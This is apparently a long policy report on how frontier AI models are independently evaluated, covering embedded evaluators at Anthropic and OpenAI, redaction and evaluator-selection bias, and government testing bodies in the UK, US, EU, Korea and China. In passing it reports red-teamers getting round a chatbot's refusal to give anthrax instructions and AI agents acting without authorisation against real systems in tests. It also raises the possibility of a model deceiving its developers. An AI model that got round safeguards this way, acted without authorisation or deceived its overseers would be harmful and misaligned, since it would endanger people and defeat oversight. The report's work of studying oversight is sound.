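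According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will lead work that includes testing Anthropic's models and their safeguards. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it could lose sales if it found that a leading model was unsafe. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. That averages at least $200 million a year for each company, while the AI Office's six contracts for technical help on AI safety are worth about €9 million in total. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

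The Office should set a minimum for each criterion instead of adding the scores together. Otherwise, an evaluator could offset a large financial tie to the provider by having excellent engineers.

### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and on 15 October Anthropic announced that a six-person METR team had started work. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the team has company equipment, a workspace, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

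According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The evaluators therefore see the information and share evidence and conclusions with the public. Anthropic also says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. An embedded team can meet the financial part of that standard more easily than the operational part, because it works in the company's offices and on its machines.

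The new terms give METR more freedom to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions. But a veto limits how much readers can learn from published reviews, because they cannot tell whether the company blocked others.

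The October terms give Anthropic no veto but let it require redactions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes these as covering certain sensitive findings. But for the assessment of research acceleration that METR published on 5 November, Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", which is most of what an embedded evaluator learns. Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence, and its stated reason was to avoid helping other AI developers move faster.

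METR could at least tell readers that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so outsiders know how much to discount the report. Redactions can be less extensive. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, a METR staff member, listed what METR had removed: details of OpenAI's assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. None of these removals affected METR's conclusions.

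In September, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is too early to speak of "verifying" or "auditing" safety, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. Published evidence lets scientists elsewhere form their own view and makes it harder for companies to get away with hiring evaluators who are too friendly. She offered METR's August investigation of the Hugging Face incident as an example, although METR withheld its prompts and code. By that standard, the November assessment was a step backwards, even though METR had far more access.

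### Four assessors at OpenAI

In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors work within scopes agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report (older terms) | METR embedded at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
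|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal risk report only | Tools and systems, close to the access of Anthropic's own risk team | Inside access within the agreed scope |
| Scope | One section of Anthropic's report | First publications cover research acceleration and another section of the report | Agreed separately with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic could veto | No veto | Independent, but OpenAI can request a delay |
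| Redaction | Any part | Any non-public information; METR can disclose that it happened and whether it mattered | Confidential information |

OpenAI's use of four assessors makes it more likely that one will catch what another misses, provided that their scopes overlap. If each examines a different subject, OpenAI gets only one opinion on each, with no other assessor to contradict it. Delaying a report can also matter as much as redacting it. If a company releases a model every two months, a report that arrives eight weeks late may describe a model that customers have already stopped using.

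METR now works inside both companies. It can compare their practices, which neither company can easily do itself, but each will worry about its secrets reaching the other. Apollo Research's co-founder Marius Hobbhahn sits on the scientific panel. If he still has a position at Apollo, the AI Office will have to decide whether Apollo's agreement with OpenAI breaches the panel's rule on contracts with providers.

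### What the AI Office is asking

The AI Office will hold an online workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. In its *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, the European Commission asks what qualifications embedded evaluators need beyond the baseline discussed in July, and how to judge an evaluator whose best work is confidential. It also raises the possibility of public grades for embedded evaluators and asks who should award them, giving the AI Office as an example.

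The call asks whether evaluators should have access to unreleased models, training data, logs, monitoring systems and incident records, and whether they should hear about new training methods in advance. It also asks how long evaluators should stay, how they could widen the scope during an evaluation, and who would settle a dispute over scope. The last question may be the most important for enforcement, because an evaluator hired to study cyberattacks might find evidence that a model is deceiving its developers, and under a fixed scope the company could tell the evaluator not to investigate.

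The Office also asks on what grounds a provider could redact or delay a report, for how long, and how evaluators should tell readers about missing material. Its last questions are about cooling-off periods between jobs and periodically replacing individual evaluators. Anthropic's redactions suggest that the grounds for redaction need to be narrow. A rule that let companies remove anything useful to a competitor would probably permit most of what Anthropic took out.

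### Levels of assurance

A report based on an afternoon with a chatbot can reach the same conclusion, in the same words, as one based on six months inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence such a conclusion deserves.

| Level | What the auditors can establish | Feasible in January 2026? |
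|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Yes, the peak of existing practice |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | More of the company's systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | No |
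| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived them in any way that matters | No |

Auditors' access should increase with the level. It can include the inside of the model, the training process, how the company divides its computing power, records of decisions and interviews with staff. If material is too sensitive to share widely, a few members of the audit team could read it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise it for them. Brundage and colleagues also want conclusions to expire automatically when an important assumption no longer holds, for example because the company has changed the model. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report, while the public might get a redacted one.

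The embedded teams have the kind of access that AAL-2 describes, but a company could hide a training run from six visitors, as it could from most of its own staff. If the AI Office receives a favourable report at AAL-1 or AAL-2, it still has to trust that the company was honest with the auditors. The proposal's many contributors also include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who have an interest in it. Even so, the levels are useful to a regulator, which could require every external report to state its level.

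Auditors also need something definite to check a company against. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Many companies promised only that they "may consider" a step or would act "as appropriate". An auditor can rarely find that a company has broken a promise like that, so a clean report on compliance with the company's own policy may mean very little.

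### Who controls the evaluation

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) ask how much control evaluators have over their own work. Their PAAI framework covers power, access, adequacy and independence. Power consists of design authority (the right to decide what to test and how) and infrastructure authority (control over the computers, data, money and model access that the tests need). Access is the terms on which others supply the resources. Adequacy is whether those resources suffice for a sound test that fits the setting. Independence is whether evaluators can choose their targets, publish freely, continue from one model to the next and test aggressively without losing access.

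The two kinds of authority combine into four situations:

- *Constrained independence*: the evaluator designs the tests and controls at least some of the infrastructure, but lacks the resources to expand or continue.
- *Dependent innovation*: the evaluator designs the tests, but someone else can withdraw what it needs to run them.
- *Execution without design*: the evaluator runs tests that others designed.
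- *Extractive collaboration*: the evaluator contributes data or labour to a project that others control.

Adan and colleagues applied the framework to 12 African evaluation projects and to three joint tests by an international network of ten government AI institutes. Evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. The study did not cover embedded teams, and METR, a well-funded American non-profit, has more bargaining power than many of the projects studied. Still, METR's position at Anthropic is closest to dependent innovation, because METR can design its own analysis but Anthropic owns the models, computers and building.

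The framework also raises a concern about the AI Office. Adan and colleagues use its role in the joint tests as their example of executing tests without designing them. Replacing a company's evaluators with officials would not guarantee independent judgement if the officials ran tests that someone else had designed.

### How an honest report can still be biased

A company can get a misleadingly favourable report from evaluators who never lie, simply by choosing among them. Suppose a model's true success rate at breaking into test networks is 10% and the agreed limit is 8%, so the model should fail. Five competent evaluators would each test it honestly. Because they use different tasks and scaffolds, their estimates are normally distributed around the true rate with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The limit is two thirds of a standard deviation below the true rate, so each evaluator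 has about a 25% chance of reporting a figure under it. The probability that at least one of the five would do so is:

1 − (1 − 0.2525)^5 ≈ 0.77

If the company knows from earlier work which evaluator tends to report the lowest figures, it can get its dangerous model passed 77% of the time, compared with 25% if it picks an evaluator at random. Real companies can't predict results that well, but the difference suggests how much the choice of evaluator alone could matter.

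Payment affects how thoroughly evaluators test. Under a fixed fee, another week spent trying to make the model succeed costs the evaluator money, and the client will not welcome a success. Even an honest firm may stop once it has done what the contract requires. Repeat business adds to the pressure. A firm that earns €500,000 for testing each of a company's four releases a year risks €2 million of annual income when it writes a harsh report.

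Dependence on a company's models can have a similar effect. Adan and colleagues cite Whittaker, who found that people who depend on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might lose them access, even when nobody censors them. Gyges (2026) makes this case against METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks do not have the power to remove their supervisors.

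Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would normally have to step aside. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, and evaluators who know nobody in the industry may also know too little about it. However, disclosure only shows that a bias is possible, and readers still have to guess its size.

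A company's comments on a draft can introduce a subtler bias. METR made minor changes to its October review after feedback from Anthropic, and some of the changes improved the method. Such feedback can correct mistakes, but companies have far more reason to point out errors that make them look bad than errors that make them look good. After several rounds of comments, most of the errors left in a report could favour the company.

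### What these evaluators do well

External evaluators have already published findings unfavorable to a company under review. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR published its original and updated reviews with a list of the differences between them.

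In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Inside access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public report in August said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, said this was more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement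 was not false, but an official who saw only that statement would have had no reason to question it and would have missed how close Anthropic thought it was to a factor of two.

Few regulators could have done this work in the same time. The AI Office's safety unit must deal with every provider, while METR had six people at one company. METR's staff have also spent years building the kinds of tests the Office now pays outsiders, including METR, to help it develop. An embedded evaluator doesn't need a formal decision for each new document, and can ask an engineer about a strange result the day it appears.

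The defence is stronger for unfavourable findings than for favourable ones. Evaluators who criticise a company that controls their access act against their own interest, so the AI Office has good reason to believe them and follow up quickly. When they report that a model is safe, the Office has to consider whether the company chose them for their leniency, whether they saw everything, and whether the unredacted evidence supports their conclusion. The Office can ask for that evidence, and it has scientists who could read it.

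### Accreditation, random assignment and repeat testing

The simplest remedy is for a regulator to decide who may conduct evaluations. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors in several tiers and creating a body to audit them, modelled on the PCAOB, the non-profit that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The new body would write standards for the government to approve and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Accreditation would keep out incompetent firms and narrow the differences between the rest, but companies could still pick the most lenient accredited firm. Strict entry requirements might also leave very few firms to choose from.

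Random assignment removes that choice. In an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, the auditors' reports became more accurate when researchers combined random assignment with central payment and repeat checks. The table applies several remedies to the earlier example, in which a model with a true success rate of 10% should fail an 8% limit.

| Arrangement | Chance that the dangerous model passes |
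|---|---|
| Company picks the most lenient of five evaluators | 77% |
| Company picks, but accreditation halves the differences between evaluators | 38% |
| Random assignment | 25% |
| Random assignment and accreditation | 9% |
| Two randomly assigned evaluators without accreditation, both of whom must pass it | 6% |

The figures assume that evaluators' errors are independent. If all five use the same weak scaffold, they will all underestimate the model, and neither random assignment nor a second opinion will help much.

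Random assignment is harder to use for embedded teams. They need months to learn a company's systems, and a randomly drawn firm may lack the right expertise or work for a competitor. The Code also lets providers choose their evaluators, so the AI Office would have to change it to impose random assignment. As a compromise, the company could choose its embedded team, and the Office could draw a second evaluator at random to recheck the most important results.

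Providers could pay fees into a shared fund, from which an independent body would hire evaluators, so that no evaluator was paid by a particular company. On the assumptions used earlier, testing 12 models a year takes 1,200 person-weeks. At €100 an hour and 40 hours a week, that costs €4.8 million before computing costs, or €800,000 for each of six providers. The expense would be small for companies of this size. But METR already works without company money, and its critics still object that it depends on companies for access to their models. A fund would therefore help most with commercial evaluators.

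Rotating staff addresses personal ties between evaluators and the company. If METR replaced two of its six people at Anthropic each year, the whole team would change in three years but always include people who knew the company. Replacing the evaluation organisation as well would go further, but only a handful of organisations have the necessary skills, and most already work with several providers. Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction.

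The AI Office could adopt repeat testing sooner than any other remedy, because it can use its own scientists or appointed experts. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in remarks covered by EconoTimes that repeatable tests matter alongside access and expertise. If the Office rechecked a random 10% of external evaluations, it would have a 41% chance of rechecking at least one of five that a firm had slanted. At 20%, the chance would be 67%. A bad result would have to carry a penalty for the firm, such as a lower score in the Office's new system.

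More checking also means more false alarms. In the example, a model with a true success rate of 6% should pass the 8% limit, but one randomly chosen evaluator would fail it 25% of the time. If two evaluators both had to find it under the limit, it would fail 44% of the time. A regulator could tolerate that error rate if it used the second test to trigger a closer look rather than to block the model automatically.

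## Testing bodies that cannot sanction and enforcers that cannot test

Government institutes avoid some of the pressures that evaluators hired by companies face, because taxpayers fund them and they have no clients to lose. But AISI and CAISI need a company's consent to test an unreleased model, and neither can make the company act on the results. California's attorney general can seek penalties from AI developers, but the state has no laboratory to test their models. New York will have a similar arrangement from January 2027.

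### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and no statute sets out its job. It had about 250 staff in August 2025. Its budget appears to be about $80 million a year, since ABC News reported that CAISI's $10 million budget is about an eighth of AISI's.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies. But AISI relies on the goodwill of the leading companies for access to new models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think this arrangement has come under threat.

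The AI Security Institute (AISI) needs no permission to test a model that anyone can download. It compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models, and found that the Chinese open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It found that the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. As the gap narrows, AISI can learn more about dangerous abilities from open models, though always some months after the leading companies' customers have had them.

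Safeguards are different because the company runs them and can change them at any time. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, describes four AISI experts trying to get anthrax instructions out of a chatbot. When it refused their request for a list of ingredients, they turned to a custom algorithm to get round the refusal.

In 2025, OpenAI asked AISI to attack the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It gave the testers access that customers do not get, including versions with some protections switched off. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI fixed some by changing its software and others by retraining its filters, and described the work publicly that September. The safeguards improved, but OpenAI had chosen to invite AISI, set the terms of access and decided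 which repairs were good enough.

If a company ignores a serious finding, the AI Security Institute (AISI) can press the company privately, warn ministers, or publish. In July 2026 it published an account of its own capability tests, in which AI agents had acted without authorisation against real systems and people 19 times in ten evaluation runs. It can also write to the prime minister. It wrote to Andy Burnham on 29 November, and his office published the letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026).

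AISI cannot delay a release, order a fix or demand a retest of the fix. A company can also refuse the first test, offer only the version already on sale, or allow three days for work that needs three weeks. Publishing test results puts pressure on a company that cares about its reputation, but an institute that embarrasses a company may find it harder to get access to its next model.

British law does little to change this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 relevant provisions in the UK as of 30 July 2026, more than in most of the jurisdictions studied. The twelve binding provisions are all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none imposes a duty on developers of general-purpose models. The UK's only working provision on reporting serious incidents is in a non-binding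 AISI template, which calls for companies to have reporting procedures but does not call for any reports. AISI still had no power to compel access in mid-November, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

A British minister who received an alarming finding from AISI would therefore have no AI regulator to send it to. The online safety regulator, for instance, could act if a model produced illegal content on a platform, but not just because the model could help someone attack a power grid.

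### CAISI in the US Commerce Department

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The administration recently renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Most documents about the center still use the old name.

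CAISI's budget leaves little room for testing. If each employee cost $250,000 in pay and overheads, $10 million would cover 40 people and no computing. Its leadership has also been unstable. The government hired and fired one director within days in April 2026. Bennet (2026) reported in July, in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, that the next director, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, had also become CAISI's acting head. CAISI still had no permanent leader in November.

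In June the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the centre harder to abolish or redirect, but would not by itself give it power over companies.

CAISI gets access to models by signing agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under which CAISI will evaluate models before release and do targeted research. CAISI also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. A change in political priorities can therefore alter what CAISI tests for.

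CAISI can also influence companies through government purchasing. It has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support evaluation when agencies acquire AI. A company can ignore a critical report from CAISI, but it may care more if the report affects a federal contract.

ABC News reports that members of Congress have been asking since August why CAISI stopped publishing its research. But CAISI either never stopped entirely or has since resumed. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released on 14 August, and guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. It also lists a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do harmful tasks, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

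CAISI's listed assessments of individual models for 2026 cover DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which are all Chinese and free for anyone to download. The public can therefore read its assessments of models it tested without permission, but learns much less about the American models it tests under its agreements. CAISI has good reasons to keep some of those results private, for example when they reveal an unfixed security flaw. But state officials in California and the AI Office in Brussels cannot act on results they have not seen.

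CAISI's instructions make it an awkward partner, particularly for foreign regulators. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the centre will be industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and will represent American interests abroad to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. If CAISI found a dangerous ability in an American model, giving the evidence to the AI Office could help cause the kind of intervention CAISI is supposed to resist. It may still share methods, which are less sensitive. AISI and CAISI have worked together on evaluations since 2024.

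ABC News also reports a disagreement over CAISI's new informal channel to the White House. Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others expect that being closer to the president will bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, because a better-funded centre would find more problems and political appointees would hear about them first.

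### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal use of their models. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

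New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has had to comply with it yet.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
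| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Who can seek or impose a penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, about the smallest that California can penalise. The EU could fine the same company up to €15 million. The American penalties can add up over several violations, but for the largest developers they would still cost less than a short delay to a product launch. Bad publicity and attention from other regulators are probably greater deterrents.

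California's Office of Emergency Services prepares for wildfires, earthquakes and other disasters. It knows how to receive an urgent warning and coordinate a response, but SB 53 does not require it to hire people who can test AI models. The law also contains nothing like the Commission's power to demand access to a model. The Attorney General can investigate, use documents from the company and hire experts for a lawsuit, but those experts would have only the access that a court ordered or the company allowed.

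The lack of testers matters more for some violations than for others. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a company fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a false statement about its risks, or breaks its own framework. Lawyers can prove that a document is missing without knowing anything about AI, and they can often use emails to prove that an incident report was late. But suppose a company's framework promises strong safeguards for any model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, and the company releases a model without them because its own tests found no such ability. To prove that the company broke its framework, the Attorney General would have to show that the tests were wrong.

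SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers and lets them sue if their employer retaliates. Their reports may be California's best source of technical evidence, because an engineer who ran the tests can explain what the published summary left out. But the state can't rely on getting these reports, because no employee may come forward, or nobody at the company may have noticed the problem.

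Incident reports also have gaps. Schwab and colleagues summarise a comparison of SB 53 with the AI Act by Gomez and others, which found no mechanism for combining related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold, and no duty to report near misses. If five companies each stopped a model's attempt at the same kind of break-in, officials might not learn that it had happened five times.

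New York's choice of the Department of Financial Services is promising because the department already supervises banks and insurers and is used to questioning companies about technical risk. Whether the new office can check a developer's claims will depend on whom it hires. A few experienced evaluators could tell the Attorney General which reports look incomplete, even if the office never runs a full test.

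### Twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China

Schwab and colleagues looked for the same split between testing and enforcement in places without a leading AI developer. They studied the European Union and 19 countries and territories, including Australia, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The sample is not random, because they chose places from a range of regions and with languages the team could read.

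The researchers started from international inventories of AI policy and searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites for texts published up to 30 July 2026. They included a document if it defined general-purpose AI or a related class, such as generative AI, or responded to risks specific to such systems. They excluded voluntary company commitments, court rulings, and anything on defence or national security. This left 101 documents, including laws, guidance, strategies and bills that had not passed.

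They then extracted the provisions on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating and verifying, prohibiting and detecting, and reporting serious incidents. By default, they made one record for each section of a document. A provision counted as evaluation or verification only if it required an identified actor to measure or check something and specified what that was. For example, a duty to hold an annual audit did not count if the text did not specify what the auditor should examine. AI models helped with much of the extraction, and outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction.

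This yielded 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, in 16 of the 20 jurisdictions.

| What the provision records | Number of the 136 |
|---|---|
| Self-assessment | 90 |
| An independent third party may do the work | 30 |
| The duty falls on a national authority | 30 |
| Creates an institute, programme or toolkit but imposes no test on anyone | 23 |
| In binding law | 6 |

The rows overlap, so they do not add up to 136. A provision that lets a company choose between testing its own model and hiring an outsider counts in both of the first two rows, so the 66% for self-assessment and the 22% for outsiders include some of the same provisions.

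Four of the six binding provisions require someone to carry out an evaluation, but only two of those apply to the company that built the model: Article 55 of the AI Act and a provision in South Korea's Framework Act. The non-binding provisions are in guidance, strategies and unpassed bills. Schwab and colleagues also found that 11 of the jurisdictions have a public body for evaluating AI, but that only the European AI Office can act on its findings.

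They interpret this as governments building the capacity to test before requiring anyone to submit to testing. The order makes some sense, since a legislature can write better requirements once officials know what tests can measure. But several of these institutes are now years old, and governments still have not imposed the requirements.

The counts are weak evidence of how well these arrangements work. One long framework split into 13 sections produces more records than a single strict article, and 13 of Australia's 25 evaluation provisions come from one state, New South Wales. The study recorded the contents of documents, so it cannot show whether companies run the tests, whether authorities read the results, or whether an authority with legal powers has anyone competent to use them. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that basing their categories partly on the AI Act contributed to the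 EU's good result. The sample also leaves out the United States and China, where companies train most of the leading models.

Formal legal powers can also be a poor guide to a regulator's influence. The study lists no binding provision for Japan, yet an expert interviewed for it said that companies understand guidance from a Japanese ministry to mean "obey". Banks in the United Arab Emirates similarly risk their licences if they ignore the central bank's guidance. A tester with no legal powers might therefore get companies to comply in a country where they expect trouble for disregarding the government. AISI has some of this informal influence too, but a California developer has less reason to worry about displeasing the British government than a Japanese bank has to worry about displeasing its own.

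### South Korea

Apart from the EU, South Korea is the only jurisdiction in the study with binding evaluation duties for model developers. Its Framework Act of 2025 and the Act's implementing decree require AI businesses to assess and manage risk. The term "AI businesses" covers companies that build or deploy models.

A model falls into Korea's most demanding class only if its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it, it is state of the art, and it meets a test of how severe its effects could be. The compute threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would normally face the extra duties in the EU but fall outside the Korean class.

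Korea also has an AI safety institute, but like the other specialist institutes in the study, it has no enforcement powers. The country therefore has binding duties and a public body that can test, but the two are not directly connected. If the institute found that a developer's risk assessment was badly wrong, it would have to persuade another authority to act.

The same gap appears in incident reporting. Neither the Framework Act nor the decree creates a channel for reporting serious incidents. The closest equivalent is in the financial supervisor's voluntary guidelines for 2026, which call for financial companies to report immediately any AI incident that has become, or might become, a systemic risk. The guidelines state no penalty for failing to report. If the same model malfunctions at a bank and a hospital, the bank should tell the financial supervisor, which may never have tested the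 model, while the hospital has no channel under the AI law for reporting it.

They are stricter than the EU's rules in one respect, because they require a report when there is a serious concern that something may happen. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a near miss reaches the AI Office only if the provider decides that it seriously undermines the case for the model's safety. A draft notice under the Framework Act, which was out for consultation when Schwab and colleagues finished their work, may close part of Korea's reporting gap for developers of the largest models.

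### Do companies cooperate more with a body that cannot fine them?

The main argument for keeping testing separate from enforcement is that companies will show more to a body that cannot punish them. An engineer has good reason to point out a weakness if she knows it will lead to a repair, but if it might lead to a fine, the company's lawyers will want to review what she discloses first.

In July 2025, CAISI's testers found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together could let an attacker take over the computer session the agent was using, with a success rate of about 50%. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, faster than any formal investigation could have moved. The law did not require OpenAI to give CAISI's testers any access, and they might never have found the flaws if OpenAI had refused it.

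AISI has also tested more than 30 advanced models, by DSIT's count, without any power to make companies take part. However, companies have reasons to cooperate besides the absence of fines. AISI gives them expert testing at no charge and, if the results are good, a government endorsement of sorts. They may also hope that helping AISI will make legislation less likely. These reasons would still apply to some extent if AISI worked alongside a regulator, so its record does not show how much of the cooperation depends on there being no penalty.

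The EU is a partial comparison. Companies gave ENISA access to their models and volunteered documents about their safety incidents to the AI Office, even though the Commission can fine them. The possibility of a fine evidently doesn't stop companies from cooperating, though it may make them more careful about what they write down. Two examples are too few to be conclusive, and neither involved the kind of internal access that AISI's testers sometimes get.

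Voluntary testing also produces a flattering sample. Schwab and colleagues point out that AISI tests the models that companies choose to submit. Suppose that 10% of new models would fail a serious test, and that companies have a rough idea which ones. They submit 95% of the models that would pass but only half of those that would fail. The share of failures among the models that nobody submits is then:

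(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.53

More than half of the missing models would fail, compared with about 6% of those the institute tested. A refusal would therefore be one of the most useful signals the institute received, but the institute has no power to act on it. The real numbers are unknown, and a company can have innocent reasons for refusing, such as a lack of staff to supervise the testers. An enforcer that heard about refusals could at least ask companies to explain them.

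Separating testing from enforcement also causes delay. Suppose an institute finds that a model can break into company networks, and the provider disputes the result. The AI Office could investigate because of the public report, but it would still have to gather its own evidence. If it needed a month to arrange access and six weeks for testing, it would have a result after about ten weeks. Some companies release new models faster than that. A shared set of tests would save some of that time, because the Office's scientists could start with the task the institute saw the model complete.

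Restrictions on sharing may matter more than delay. An institute that promised a company confidentiality can't simply pass its logs to a regulator, and trying to would damage its access to other companies. The enforcer then receives a conclusion without the evidence, or never learns that the institute reached one. The problem is worse across borders. AISI answers to British ministers, who may not want to start a dispute between Brussels and an American company investing in the UK.

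Combining testing and enforcement in one body solves the sharing problem but creates others. Staff who want a company's help may soon be building a case against it, and the company will treat every informal question as part of an investigation. Scientists may also feel pressure to produce findings that justify an action the institution has already decided to take. A separate institute can publish results that contradict the regulator's position in either direction, so its findings are more believable when the two agree.

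The weakest part of the separate model is its reliance on goodwill, which can fail without anyone breaking a promise. A company can change its chief executive, fall behind a competitor or decide that two weeks of outside testing is too long. Governments can lose interest too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AISI's access is under threat. If a company withdrew, the UK would have no way to replace that access, while the EU could still use its legal powers, though slowly.

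A country could keep a separate institute and still fix the worst of these problems. It could give the institute a legal right to test the most capable models before release and penalize companies only for refusing access, so that a bad test result would never itself lead to a fine. The institute would keep ordinary weaknesses confidential while the company fixed them. It would have to notify the regulator only in a short list of serious cases, such as a danger to life, a refusal to fix a severe flaw, or evidence that the company had misled the testers. The regulator would then use its own powers to collect the proof.

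Companies would know the list in advance, so they could speak freely about most problems. They might become guarded about the serious ones, which would be a real loss, but a promise of confidentiality is also hardest to defend in those cases. California and New York could try a simpler version by agreeing with CAISI on when it would alert them, although CAISI's current instructions and closeness to the White House make that unlikely in the near term.

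## Government testing before release in China and the United States

In China, a company needs official approval before it can offer most chatbots to the public, so the government can demand tests and refuse a launch if it dislikes the results. American law has no such requirement. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models three days after their release, and OpenAI then limited the launch of its next model at the government's request.

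### How a Chinese service gets approved

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023. They require a security assessment and registration for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots. A company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China falls outside the measures, however capable the model is.

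The provider first tests its own service against the national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but officials use it to judge applications. The provider can run the tests itself or hire an outside assessor, and it does not have to use a designated laboratory. TC260-003, the 2024 technical document the standard is based on, required three people to sign a self-assessment: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment, and the person responsible for its legal part.

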